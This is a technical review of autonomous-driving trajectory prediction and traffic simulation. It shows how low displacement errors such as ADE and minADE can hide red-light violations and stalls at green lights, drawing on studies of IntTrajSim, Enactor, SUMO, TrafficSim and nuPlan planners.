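Taking the minimum error across samples does not penalise a model for predicting a plausible turn the driver did not make, which is why *PRECOG* (2019) defends a closely related measure. But it also does not penalise a sample that drives through a red light when the real driver did not. An evaluator needs the traffic rules as well as the recording to penalise the red-light violation and not the turn.

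Chen and colleagues illustrate this case for road boundaries with two sets of predictions that have the same minFDE, although one includes trajectories that no driver should follow. In their overall results, HiVT had the lowest minADE of the five models, at 0.66 metres, but also the lowest admissibility score, at 0.812. TNT, the least accurate model, had a minADE of 0.95 metres and the highest admissibility score, at 0.861. Chen and colleagues attribute TNT's higher admissibility to its design, which ties its trajectory endpoints to lane centre lines.

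The minimum can also affect what a model learns. Knoche and colleagues describe a common training method, winner-takes-all, which corrects the positions of only the predicted trajectory closest to the recorded one. The model can therefore keep predicting an unlawful trajectory as long as another prediction is closer to the recorded one. This does not apply to the Florida intersection models, which train on the probability of the recorded path instead.

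The sample closest to the recording need not be lawful, as the braking example shows, so even a minADE of a few centimetres does not prove that the model produced any lawful sample. Samples from a real model are also rarely independent. If the model has settled on a single behaviour, a fault known as mode collapse, the predicted vehicle may run the light in all six samples or in none. If it fails to brake in all six, minADE will be high in that window, and only averaging over other windows will hide the failure.

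### Each new test restarts from what the driver really did

Ranjan and colleagues ran an open-loop test on six minutes of real traffic video. They made 60,472 overlapping two-second predictions, starting at many points in each vehicle's track. Each prediction started from the recorded track, so if the model's car failed to brake in one, the next still started from a car that had braked.

A small displacement error hides a failure to set off on green particularly well. A model might always predict that a stationary car will stay where it is. In one two-second window, the real car waits for a second, then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and travels one metre. The predicted car stays still, so the ADE is 0.19 metres (0.17 if averaged continuously). This is about the same as the error for the slightly wrong braking in the first example, although here the model failed to predict that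 the car would set off.

Most windows contain less error than that. Suppose the true car waits for 30 seconds and an evaluator starts a new two-second window every tenth of a second. That gives 300 windows, the last of which begins just as the car pulls away. In the first 280, the car stands still throughout and the model's error is zero. The remaining 20 include some of the start, and their average ADE is 0.40 metres. Over all 300 windows, the ADE is less than three centimetres. So a model that never predicted a car setting off could still have an excellent score on waiting cars.

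Later windows are no more revealing, because their input includes the recorded start of the movement that the model failed to predict. Once the history contains a second of acceleration, the model only has to continue it. Similarly, a model that never predicts the start of braking can still predict the rest of a stop accurately when its input shows a car already slowing down.

The few windows that do contain the change are also hard for good models. Oh and Peng describe a car waiting 13 metres from a red light at an intersection in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The sensible forecast was that it would stay put, but the light turned green 0.35 seconds later and the car drove off, so the forecast was badly wrong. A model given only the current colour of the light can't predict when it will change. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a large error in such a window whether the model would respond correctly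 as soon as the light turned green or would never respond. Distinguishing the two requires windows that begin after the light turns green but before the car moves, and that interval is short because drivers react quickly.

A longer horizon makes complete failures easier to detect. In an eight-second window, the car that sets off after one second could be more than 40 metres down the road by the end, so a prediction that it never moved would have an error of many metres. But with six samples, minADE is again low if just one of them pulls away at about the right time.

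In closed loop, the model's input is not reset to the recorded trajectory. Once the model has kept a car still for two seconds in the IntTrajSim procedure, the car's whole input history shows it standing still. If the model then predicts more of the same, the car stays at the line through the green phase and blocks everyone behind it. Restarting from true history also prevents small errors from building up. *Heterogeneous Interaction Modeling With Reduced Accumulated Error for Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes this build-up in models that predict step by step from their own earlier output. But a car can fail to set off without any build-up of error, because the model predicts from the start that it will stay still. That prediction is correct for most of the red phase and becomes wrong only when the car should set off.

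## Why do models trained on lawful driving run red lights and stop on green?

A car's last second of movement usually predicts what it will do next very well. During a 30-second wait at a red light, with ten steps a second, a model that repeats the last movement is right at 299 of the 300 steps. A network trained on lawful traffic may therefore learn to continue a car's motion long before it learns what the light means. This could explain why some cars drive through red lights and others stay stopped on green. Researchers have also suggested that small errors build up, that recordings leave out what drivers were reacting to, and that the models lack a reference for where to stop. Some of the evidence for these explanations concerns traffic lights much less directly than the rest.

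### Copying past motion

The Florida models train on likelihood, so one can calculate how little they gain from learning the signal. Suppose a network has learned only that a waiting car has a 1 in 300 chance of setting off at each step. Learning to predict the exact moment from the light would lower its average negative log-likelihood by 0.022 per step. Halving the spread of its predicted positions in both directions, with its errors shrinking to match, would lower it by 1.39, about 60 times as much. As long as the predicted positions can become more precise, training probably favours better extrapolation over attention to the light.

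*ChauffeurNet* (2018), which describes a driving model trained on about 60 days of human driving, explains how a model that relies on a car's past motion can fail to brake for a stop sign. In most of the training examples of drivers approaching a stop sign, the driver is already slowing down when the example starts. The network can predict those examples well by continuing the deceleration, without using the sign. When the network drives from its own predictions, it brakes only if it is already braking, so it never begins. To fix this, the developers deleted the past motion from half of the training examples, leaving only the car's current position.

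These errors are an example of causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) defines this as a failure to identify what caused the expert's actions. Imitation learning means training a model to reproduce an expert's behaviour. In the paper's example, a car has a dashboard lamp that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that receives an image of the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the lamp, then fail to brake for a pedestrian because the lamp is off.

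In their notation, a recording gives p(a | x), the probability of action a given observation x. Driving requires p(a | do(x)), the probability that the expert would take action a if someone set x by hand. The two differ completely for the lamp, because switching it on by hand would not make the driver brake. Recent speed is harder to handle because it partly causes what a driver does next, so a designer can't just remove it.

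To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs of networks learning five simple control tasks and video games. In their plotted results, the networks given this input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did, even though the extra information should have made the tasks easier. In the game Pong, these networks predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data but played worse.

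The paper also reprints an earlier group's results from driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When it drove, it had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3). The collision counts varied widely, but the network with past positions did worse on every driving measure.

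Researchers call stalling on green the inertia problem. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks to drive in CARLA, a driving simulator, from camera images and the car's own speed. The program they learned from always obeyed the traffic rules, so the networks, much like the Florida models, had no bad driving to copy. In the training data, a stationary car nearly always stays still at the next moment. The networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, then stopped too often and had trouble starting again.

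Codevilla and colleagues counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still with no throttle for at least the last eight seconds before the time limit. The share of such failures rose as they increased the training data from 2 hours to 100, presumably because the extra hours contained more of the same waiting. They then trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image, which forces it to extract visual cues such as the state of the light. This raised the share of completed trips in an empty, unfamiliar town from 66% to 90%, though some cars still got stuck.

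Researchers are still working on the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a paper on robot control, treats inertia and the copying of past actions as two instances of causal confusion. It notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one instance works on another. It also argues that when copying an input reproduces part of the target exactly, no amount of data will remove the shortcut, because copying is then the correct solution to the training problem. Copying is only almost correct at a traffic light, so more examples of lights changing could help, even if more hours of ordinary traffic do not.

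For the Florida models the evidence is indirect, because Ranjan and colleagues never trained a version without past motion. The stalls on green look like inertia, but cars often stalled just as the queue in front of them pulled away. This fits poorly with inertia. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that movement by other vehicles can prompt a stalled car to start, which makes inertia failures less of a problem in traffic than on empty roads. IntTrajSim also received each car's past motion, yet its cars almost never stalled on green, which is further evidence that copying isn't enough to cause stalling.

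### Does changing the light change the prediction?

A more direct test would hold a car's history fixed, change only the colour of the light, and compare the two predictions. In the notation above, this estimates p(a | do(light)).

Most published signal experiments train one model with the signal and another without it, then compare their errors. Earlier studies found a difference of two to five centimetres this way, and Oh and Peng's 2019 study also measured the effect of including the signal as an input. D2-TPred, a 2022 predictor cited by Ranjan and colleagues, explicitly models the abrupt change in motion at a signal as a dependency. Comparing models with and without the signal shows how much it improves forecasts on average, but not whether a particular trained model will stop at a red light.

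*ChauffeurNet* comes closest to the direct test, though with stop signs rather than traffic lights. The paper tested its model in 20 simulated scenarios with the stop sign present and 20 without it, and the model behaved correctly in all of them. A similar test with other vehicles gave the same result. A network trained by imitation can therefore learn to respond to the right cause. However, every version compared in the paper had half of its past motion deleted in training, so the experiments do not show how often the car would have missed the sign without that remedy.

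Nobody has reported such a test on the Florida models, though it would distinguish between several explanations. Suppose a car is 20 metres from the stop line, travelling at a steady 10 metres per second. If the predicted path is the same for red and green, the network is continuing past motion and ignoring the signal. If the car brakes on red but stops beyond the line, the network responds to the signal but predicts the wrong stopping point. If the car brakes correctly when the model is given a recorded history but not when it is given its own earlier predictions, accumulated error is the more likely cause.

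The violation counts rule out the simplest version of the copying explanation, in which the network ignores the signal everywhere. Under IntTrajSim, all 359 northbound cars obeyed the red light and none stalled on green. If the network neglects the light, it does so only in some situations, such as the westbound approach.

### Small errors that build up

A model learns from the states that lawful drivers reach. When its own errors put a car outside those states, such as slightly too fast or too close to the stop line, the model has fewer relevant examples to draw on and is more likely to make another error.

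Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on how bad this can get. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let J be the expected total cost over T steps, and let ε be the average probability that the model acts differently from the expert in the states the expert visits. Then

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the model visits the same states as the expert, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most the error rate at that step. After the mistake, the worst case is a penalty of 1 at every remaining step, and at most T steps remain. The error rates over all steps add up to Tε, and multiplying by T gives T²ε.

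Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a mistake at each step, independent of earlier steps, and never recovers from one. In a 20-step, two-second test, it will spend an average of 0.2 steps in error, or about 1% of the time. On a 300-step trip through the intersection, the average is 41 steps, or 14%, though the upper bound is 90. The chance of a mistake at each step is the same in both cases, so the two-second test can make the model look far more reliable than it is as a driver.

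The bound's assumptions fit traffic only loosely. It treats each action as either matching the expert's or not, but a predicted position is always off by some amount, so we have to decide how large an error counts as a mistake. It also assumes that the model never recovers. If each mistake adds at most u to the cost before the car is back on course, the total extra cost is at most uTε, which grows in proportion to the horizon rather than its square. For u = 20, the limit for the 300-step trip is 6. But ε must then be the error rate in the states the model itself reaches, and ordinary training does not control that rate.

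Red-light running also differs from the quantity in the bound because a car can run a given light only once. The chance that a car runs the light because of a mistake is at most Tε, or 30% in this example. This limit grows in proportion to the length of the trip, whereas the limit on how long cars spend in error after a mistake grows with the square of the length.

De Haan and colleagues call DAgger the most widely used way to reduce a model's error rate in the states its own driving leads to. The model drives, an expert says what it would have done in each state the model reached, and the model trains on those answers. This takes a lot of work when the expert is human, but it could take little for the Florida models, since SUMO can calculate a safe speed from almost any state.

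Experiments confirm that accumulated error affects driving. *ChauffeurNet* tested cars that started off-centre and at an angle on a curved road, in 20 variations. A model trained only on recorded driving recovered in none of them. Models also trained on artificially disturbed trajectories recovered in at least half, and the two best recovered in all 20. This is direct evidence about steering, but the model trained only on recorded driving had no difficulty stopping at red lights in simple scenarios.

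Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, found that abnormal behaviour became more frequent over nine-second rollouts of CAT-K, a traffic simulator trained on Waymo's recordings. Accumulated error would produce this pattern, but some of the increase could occur because cars need time to reach a traffic light before they can run it.

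In the Florida results, the signs of accumulated error appear on a different approach from the red-light violations. Reversing is one such sign, since it usually happened in unfamiliar situations. All 26 of IntTrajSim's reversing cars were eastbound, as were all 11 of its unsafe decelerations, while westbound cars committed nearly all the red-light violations. Westbound errors could have built up less visibly, but these counts give no evidence that the cars running the light were in unusual states before they reached it.

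Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line between accumulated error and copying. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites earlier work that rejects causal confusion as an explanation and attributes the same failures to the difference between the states the expert encounters and those the model encounters. For a car stuck at a green light, the two explanations describe much the same thing, because the model is continuing a motionless history that it created itself.

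### Causes that the recording leaves out

Wang and colleagues propose a different cause for unexplained stops. Most large driving datasets come from sensors on a single vehicle, which have limited range and can't see through other vehicles. If the car ahead brakes for an obstacle that these sensors can't detect, the recording contains the braking but not the reason for it. A network trained on such recordings learns that cars sometimes stop on a clear road. It may then produce these stops in simulation when nothing is in the way, even though it receives every vehicle in the scene.

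*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the same structure in terms of causal inference. The hazard is a hidden variable that affects both the braking and the brake light. If the model's input omits the hazard, the brake light becomes the best available predictor of braking. Missing causes can therefore make a model copy past motion more, since that motion is often the only evidence of what the driver was reacting to.

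In a Waymo recording described by Wang and colleagues, a car slows down, probably for a waiting vehicle that the sensors captured poorly, and drops out of the recording after about four seconds. CAT-K reproduces the slowing and continues it until the car stops in the middle of the road with no vehicle in front of it. The researchers' correction method keeps the car moving.

They also generated 32 rollouts from each of 15,000 recorded scenes and labelled the simulated behaviour automatically. About 13% of the labelled steps in the training portion were abnormal, and 27% of those were abnormal stops, where a vehicle driving normally stopped with no blocking vehicle, red light or sharp turn ahead. Unexplained stops are therefore common, at roughly one step in 28, but inertia could produce them just as well as missing causes could.

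Wang and colleagues did not run an experiment that withholds a cause from the training data and then restores it. This would be easy in SUMO. A researcher could train one model on complete simulated traffic and another on only the parts of that traffic that a single car's sensors could detect, then count each model's unexplained stops. Until someone does this, the explanation is plausible but rests on one case.

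This explanation can't apply to the Florida models in its original form, because their training data included every vehicle. But designers can also leave a cause out of a model's input. In SUMO's own traffic, all 44 cars that slowed or stopped inside the intersection were turning left from the westbound approach. They were probably yielding to oncoming traffic, since SUMO's 32 near misses were split evenly between those left-turning cars and eastbound cars going straight. IntTrajSim's input was limited to vehicles in the car's own lane, so it had no information about oncoming cars.

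The effect was the opposite of what Wang and colleagues describe. IntTrajSim didn't reproduce the unexplained stops, and none of its westbound left-turning cars stopped inside the intersection. Leaving out a cause can apparently remove necessary stops as well as add needless ones. This omission can explain at most 39 of the 168 westbound red-light violations, because the other 129 were by cars turning right or going straight, which have no oncoming traffic to wait for.

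### Enactor and the position of the car ahead

The explanation with the most direct experimental support comes from Enactor, the Florida group's 2026 model. Enactor describes each vehicle by its distance and direction from the centre of the intersection, along with its speed and heading. It also receives up to ten neighbouring vehicles, nearby pieces of lane, and the end point of the lane together with the colour of its signal. It predicts a distribution over the car's speed s and heading α at the next step. A fixed formula then moves the car, where Δt is a tenth of a second:

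x(t+1) = x(t) + s(t+1) Δt cos α(t+1)

y(t+1) = y(t) + s(t+1) Δt sin α(t+1)

Ranjan and colleagues designed the model's training to counter accumulated error. They start by giving it only true histories, then replace a growing share of them with the model's own predictions, so that it has trained on its own errors before it has to predict without true histories.

The two tested versions were identical except that one also received the position of the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead in the same lane, if there was one.

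| Count over 4,000 seconds | Without the bumper position | With the bumper position |
|---|---|---|
| Red-light violations | 199 | 5 |
| Pre-stopbar stoppages | 37 | 4 |
| Mid-intersection stoppages | 7 | 16 |
| Unsafe decelerations | 6 | 6 |
| TTC below one second | 577 | 366 |

The version without the bumper position also provides evidence about accumulated error. It had the same training on its own predictions, and its cars took 27.2 seconds on average to get through, close to SUMO's 28.2. Its cars still ran 199 red lights, so that training was not enough to make them stop.

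Ranjan and colleagues found that, without the extra input, the model overshot stops behind other vehicles as well as stops at the line. From this they concluded that the model lacked a geometric reference for where to stop, and that the bumper supplied one.

This makes sense for a car joining a queue. It's less obvious why the new input should help the first car at the stop line, where the input is empty because there is no vehicle ahead. Both versions already received the end point of the lane, which gives the line's position. Earlier models had similar information and still ran the light, so a missing stop line can't be the reason. The position input hardly changed the total in the first 2025 study, and IntTrajSim received the coordinates of the stop line itself.

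A better explanation may be that cars facing the same red light stop in different places in the training data. As Ranjan and colleagues noted when they introduced IntTrajSim, a driver in a traditional car-following model reacts only to the vehicle in front if there is one, and to the signal only if there isn't. With SUMO's default gap of one metre and about seven metres per queued car, the first car therefore stops 1 metre before the line, the second 8 metres and the third 15. A network that can't easily tell the first car from the others has to learn one rule for all of them, so its stopping points are likely to be imprecise. The bumper input separates the cases, because the car should stop behind the bumper when one is present and at the line when none is.

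The version without the bumper input could in principle have worked out which vehicle was ahead from the list of neighbours. That list gives each vehicle's position, speed and heading but not where the vehicle ends, so adding the bumper made the relationship to the vehicle ahead both explicit and more exact.

A network that has learned to make cars follow the vehicle ahead may also make them follow it through a red light. The 199 violations would then include fewer than 199 separate failures to stop, and correcting the first car in each group would remove many violations at once. Sorting the violations by whether the car had a vehicle ahead when it crossed would test this, but the published counts do not separate these cases.

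The fall in stalls from 37 to 4 is easier to understand. When the queue moves off, the bumper ahead moves away, so the network's input changes clearly at the moment the car should start. This cue doesn't prevent every stall. Ranjan and colleagues trained a new copy of Enactor for a version of the intersection without the middle lanes on the eastbound and westbound approaches. It ran only one red light but had 20 stalls before the line, against 3 in SUMO's own traffic. It also had 82 mid-intersection stoppages against SUMO's 41, which the researchers attribute to cars accelerating too slowly after the light turned green.

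That second model makes it less likely that the drop to 5 violations was luck, since two separately trained models with the bumper input both had very few. But the researchers trained the version without the bumper input only for the first intersection, and they report no repeat runs. Chance differences in training can be large. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. One collided with other vehicles much more often, while the other tended to stop without any danger present. Training each Enactor version several times would show how much of the difference between 199 and 5 comes from the bumper input.

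## Does a lower displacement error go with fewer violations?

A lower displacement error sometimes goes with fewer violations, but not reliably enough to choose a traffic model by. Few researchers have published both displacement errors and red-light violations for the same models. Ranjan and colleagues did in their June 2026 microsimulation paper, which compares IntTrajSim and Enactor at two simulated intersections.

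### IntTrajSim and Enactor at two intersections

The first site is the Gainesville intersection from the earlier experiments, and the second is the same intersection with the middle lanes removed. Ranjan and colleagues trained both models separately for each site. The displacement errors below cover two seconds of prediction, and the violation counts come from closed-loop runs of 4,000 seconds. SUMO's own drivers are the reference.

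| | Site 1: SUMO | Site 1: IntTrajSim | Site 1: Enactor | Site 2: SUMO | Site 2: IntTrajSim | Site 2: Enactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | – | 0.183 m | 0.137 m | – | 0.122 m | 0.128 m |
| FDE | – | 0.462 m | 0.279 m | – | 0.309 m | 0.269 m |
| Red-light violations | 0 | 169 | 5 | 0 | 278 | 1 |
| Pre-stopbar stoppages | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Mid-intersection stoppages | 44 | 1 | 16 | 41 | 234 | 82 |
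| Unsafe decelerations | 0 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| TTC below one second | 32 | 378 | 366 | 42 | 794 | 534 |

At the second site, IntTrajSim has an ADE six millimetres lower than Enactor's but produces 278 red-light violations to Enactor's one. Choosing by ADE would therefore select the model with far more violations. Enactor has the lower FDE, by four centimetres.

The two scores disagree because the models' errors grow at different rates. IntTrajSim's FDE is about 2.5 times its ADE at both sites, while Enactor's is 2.0 to 2.1 times. Over 20 steps, this ratio is 1.9 for an error that grows in proportion to time and 2.8 for one that grows with the square of time, like the braking error in the earlier example. So on average, IntTrajSim starts out closer to the true path at the second site but drifts away from it faster. Enactor would probably have done better on both scores in a test over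 five or eight seconds. The gap might have been large, since a car that runs a red light is soon tens of metres from one that stopped.

At the first site, Enactor has both lower displacement error and fewer red-light violations than IntTrajSim. Its ADE is a quarter lower, its FDE is 40% lower, and it has 5 violations compared with 169. The other counts follow the errors less closely. Enactor has more stalls on green and almost as many near misses as IntTrajSim. Without its extra processing step, IntTrajSim had only 258 near misses, well below Enactor's 366. Enactor also has about 11 times as many near misses as SUMO, the reference, at the first site and 13 times as many at the second. Ranjan and colleagues name these close encounters as the model's main remaining weakness. Near misses can evidently be common even when the average error is only 13 or 14 centimetres.

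IntTrajSim's displacement errors and violations also changed in opposite directions between the sites. Its ADE and FDE were both a third lower at the second intersection, but its red-light violations rose from 169 to 278. The second site has fewer lanes and longer queues, so it may be harder to drive, although the lower displacement errors make it look easier.

A single pair of models is enough to show that a lower ADE doesn't guarantee fewer violations, but not how often the model with the lower ADE has more violations. The six-millimetre difference might disappear or reverse if the researchers retrained both models, since they report only one copy of each per site. But the result doesn't depend on which model has the slightly lower ADE, because even equal ADEs would fail to distinguish a model with one violation from a model with 278.

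The comparison also doesn't isolate a cause, because Enactor differs from IntTrajSim in its inputs, output and training. A cleaner test would compare the two versions of Enactor that differ only in whether they receive the leading car's bumper position as an input. These had 199 and 5 violations, but Ranjan and colleagues published no displacement error for the version without that input. If that error were close to 0.137 metres, this would be the clearest known case of a low displacement error hiding violations.

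### SUMO has a large error but stays on the road

SUMO shows the reverse pattern, with orderly driving but a large displacement error. Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, converted Waymo's recorded scenes into SUMO road networks and used SUMO's hand-written rules to control the vehicles. On the 2024 edition of Waymo's eight-second simulation benchmark, SUMO had a minADE of 5.83 metres, compared with 1.41 to 1.88 metres for the six learned systems.

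Liang then extended the runs to 60 seconds for SUMO and two of the learned systems.

| Simulator | minADE over 8 s | Off-road rate over 60 s | Collision rate over 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 1.54 m | 2.1% | 0.35% |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 1.88 m | 15.3% | 25.1% |
| SUMO | 5.83 m | 0.7% | 0.47% |

SUMO had by far the largest error and the lowest off-road rate. Its collision rate was slightly higher than SMART's.

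Much of SUMO's displacement error probably comes from sending cars to the wrong places. The Waymo data do not include each car's route, so Liang's program searches the road network for a plausible one and favours main roads over side roads. If the real driver turned off and the simulated car goes straight on, the simulated car can obey every rule and still finish tens of metres from the real car's recorded position. Signals cause a similar problem because the program receives only the first second of signal states and keeps the last known state for the rest of the run. A SUMO car may therefore wait at a light that had already changed in reality. This increases its displacement error, even though it is correct to stop at the simulated signal.

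The off-road result is less impressive than it looks, because SUMO normally moves vehicles along lanes, so they have little opportunity to leave the road. Liang also did not count red-light violations. But the benchmark does show that a simulator can have a large minADE and still produce orderly traffic, so a large minADE alone is not a good reason to reject one.

Between the two learned systems, the one with the lower error also behaves better. SMART beats TrafficBots on all three measures, but by very different margins. TrafficBots' minADE is 22% higher than SMART's, while its collision rate is about 70 times as high.

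This is partly because eight seconds is too short for some failures to appear. In one of SMART's runs, northbound and southbound cars correctly wait for the cross traffic to clear, then pull away after 48 seconds. The cars turning left then fail to yield to oncoming traffic, and several vehicles collide in the intersection over the next four seconds.

### TrafficSim reported both figures in 2021

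*TrafficSim* (Suo, Regalado and colleagues, 2021) already showed the mismatch. The researchers built a learned simulator that drives every vehicle in recorded city scenes and compared it with six other models. Each model generated 15 versions of every scene, each 12 seconds long. The researchers averaged displacement error over all vehicles for the first eight seconds of each version and kept the result for the version closest to the recording. They also calculated a single violation rate, which covered vehicles leaving the area open to them and vehicles ignoring a red light.

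| Model | Approach | ADE of the closest version | Rule violations | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrafficSim | Learned, trained on its own rollouts | 0.57 m | 2.77% | 0.50% |
| AdversarialIL | Imitation learning | 1.19 m | 8.34% | 10.05% |
| DataAug | Imitation learning | 1.22 m | 8.23% | 3.78% |
| ILVM | Motion forecasting | 1.33 m | 4.37% | 2.90% |
| MTP | Motion forecasting | 1.47 m | 9.67% | 11.00% |
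| ESP | Motion forecasting | 1.56 m | 4.79% | 4.08% |
| IDM | Hand-written rules | 3.03 m | 0.25% | 1.19% |

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a set of car-following rules similar to SUMO's default driver, had the largest error and the fewest violations. It had fewer violations than even the human drivers in the recordings, who broke the rules 1.26% of the time by the same measure. IDM's cars follow lane centre lines and treat a red light as an obstacle, so both kinds of violation are rare by design. TrafficSim had the smallest error of all the models and the fewest violations of any learned model.

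The models in between show no clear order. The two imitation-learning models came closer to the recordings than ILVM did, but had nearly twice its violation rate. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 when they agree completely to −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For error and violations, it is −0.18 across all seven models and 0.31 across the six learned ones. With so few models, neither value is distinguishable from no relationship.

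Suo and colleagues also tested simpler versions of TrafficSim, which are easier to compare because they share most of their design. One version planned half a second ahead and had an ADE of 0.88 metres and a violation rate of 10.2%. Another planned five seconds ahead and had a higher ADE, 0.99 metres, but a violation rate of 3.4%. As at the second Florida site, the model with fewer violations had the lower FDE, 1.72 metres compared with 2.04.

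A lower FDE didn't always go with fewer violations either, although late errors seem more likely to show whether a car stopped. DataAug had a lower FDE than ILVM, but its predictions broke the rules nearly twice as often. IDM had the worst FDE of all.

Displacement error and violation rate can fall together. When Suo and colleagues trained the half-second version on its own rollouts, its ADE fell to 0.54 metres and its violation rate to 3.3%.

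The displacement errors in this study come from closed-loop rollouts, so the mismatch can't be explained by the reset to recorded history that hides failures in open-loop tests. Even when the model has driven the car itself, the car's distance from its recorded position is a poor indicator of rule-breaking. The study's violation rate doesn't separate red-light running from leaving the road, so the models could rank differently on red lights alone.

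### Studies that control one car

A larger group of studies tests whether a model's error on recorded data predicts how well a vehicle drives. In all of them, the system under test controls one car, while the surrounding vehicles follow a recording or a separate driving model, so the car's mistakes can't spread through a street of cars driven by the same model. Most also measure driving by collisions, progress or comfort, and give little or no weight to traffic signals. They are therefore indirect evidence about simulated intersections, but they cover many more models than the Florida comparison.

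Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in the CARLA simulator. They tested the networks at several stages of training, on 25 trips at a time, and compared the share of completed trips with the average squared steering error on recorded data. In an unfamiliar town, the correlation was only 0.39 among the better half of the models. (This and the other correlations from CARLA below ignore the sign; a higher value means that lower error went with better driving.)

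The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added validation images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble what a car sees after it has drifted off course, so they test whether the network can recover. Scoring only whether the network correctly chose left, right or straight on also raised the correlation, to 0.65 with the original camera alone.

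They also examined two networks with similar steering errors. One crashed in every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. A brief mistake in a turn barely affects the average error over hours of driving. The study did not test for failures to stop or set off, because an automated expert controlled the throttle and brake throughout.

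Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a negative relationship between open-loop and closed-loop scores. They tested planners on 1,118 scenes in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The open-loop score, from 0 to 100, rewards small errors in position and heading over eight seconds. The closed-loop score covers collisions, staying on the road, driving direction, progress, speed limits and comfort. The paper's listed components do not include red lights.

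| Planner | Approach | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with a learned correction | 84 | 92 |

These closed-loop scores come from runs in which the other vehicles react to the tested car. Leaving out PDM-Hybrid, the correlation between the two columns is −0.92. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between rule-based and learned planners, which also separates IDM from the other models in the TrafficSim comparison. In one scene, IDM chose a different lane from the human driver, which greatly worsened its open-loop result although it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane, then drifted off the road as its errors built up.

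PDM-Hybrid shows most directly that the open-loop score can improve without any change in driving. It takes the path planned by PDM-Closed and adds a learned correction only to positions more than two seconds ahead. The simulator's steering and speed controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, so the car drives exactly as it does with PDM-Closed, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84.

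The same study supports the earlier explanation that models copy past motion. Dauner and colleagues tested a version of PDM-Open that received only the car's current state. Adding the previous two seconds of motion raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score from 51 to 38. A developer who chose inputs by open-loop error would have kept the past motion, even though it made the car drive worse.

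### Errors in forecasting other cars

Those planners and steering networks choose the test car's movements, whereas a trajectory predictor in an automated vehicle usually only supplies forecasts to a planner. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, paired ten predictors with two planners in SUMMIT, a simulator of dense urban traffic. The predictors ranged from a constant-velocity model to several kinds of neural network. The researchers judged the resulting driving by how often the car came within a metre of others, its average speed and the smoothness of its motion.

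ADE did not correlate strongly with driving performance when measured on fixed recordings, but it did when measured during the simulated drives. The results differ because the planner acts on the forecasts and nearby drivers then respond to its car. For example, a predictor that makes the car brake too often creates traffic situations that are not in the recordings. Measuring ADE during the drives tests the forecasts in the situations the planner faces. Computing time also affected driving performance, since an accurate forecast is less useful if it arrives late.

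This is the best evidence in favour of displacement error, and it supports measuring the error in an interactive simulation. But the result doesn't transfer easily to a model that drives every car. Tran and colleagues compare forecasts with the movements of vehicles that the predictor does not control. If the predictor controls them all, the same calculation compares its forecasts with its own driving. A model that always runs the red light could predict that it will do so and get an ADE of zero. Once a researcher has an interactive simulator with traffic signals, counting violations takes little extra work.

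Da and colleagues found that ADE was no better a guide in individual scenes. They ran three predictors with one planner through 9,059 recorded scenes and correlated each predictor's error with the quality of the driving. A larger ADE went with slightly *better* overall driving (correlations from 0.34 to 0.40). ADE's correlation with collisions was close to zero for all three predictors, at most 0.12 in absolute value.

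Fast-moving traffic could explain this result, because it tends to produce both large position errors and efficient trips, and the overall score rewards efficiency. The larger errors themselves are unlikely to have improved the driving. The figures suggest that a low ADE in a given scene does not indicate that the car drove safely there. They do not show whether the predictor with the lowest average ADE would be the best choice, because Da and colleagues correlated results across scenes for one predictor at a time.

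### How much a moderate correlation is worth

The result most favourable to displacement error itself comes from a study of a car's own planned path. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 variants of a driving network in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. They compared error on recorded data with a driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. FDE correlated more strongly with the driving score than the two errors that had looked promising in the 2018 study, which had correlations of 0.56 and 0.22. The best existing measure reached about 0.61, so FDE's correlation was between 0.56 and about 0.61.

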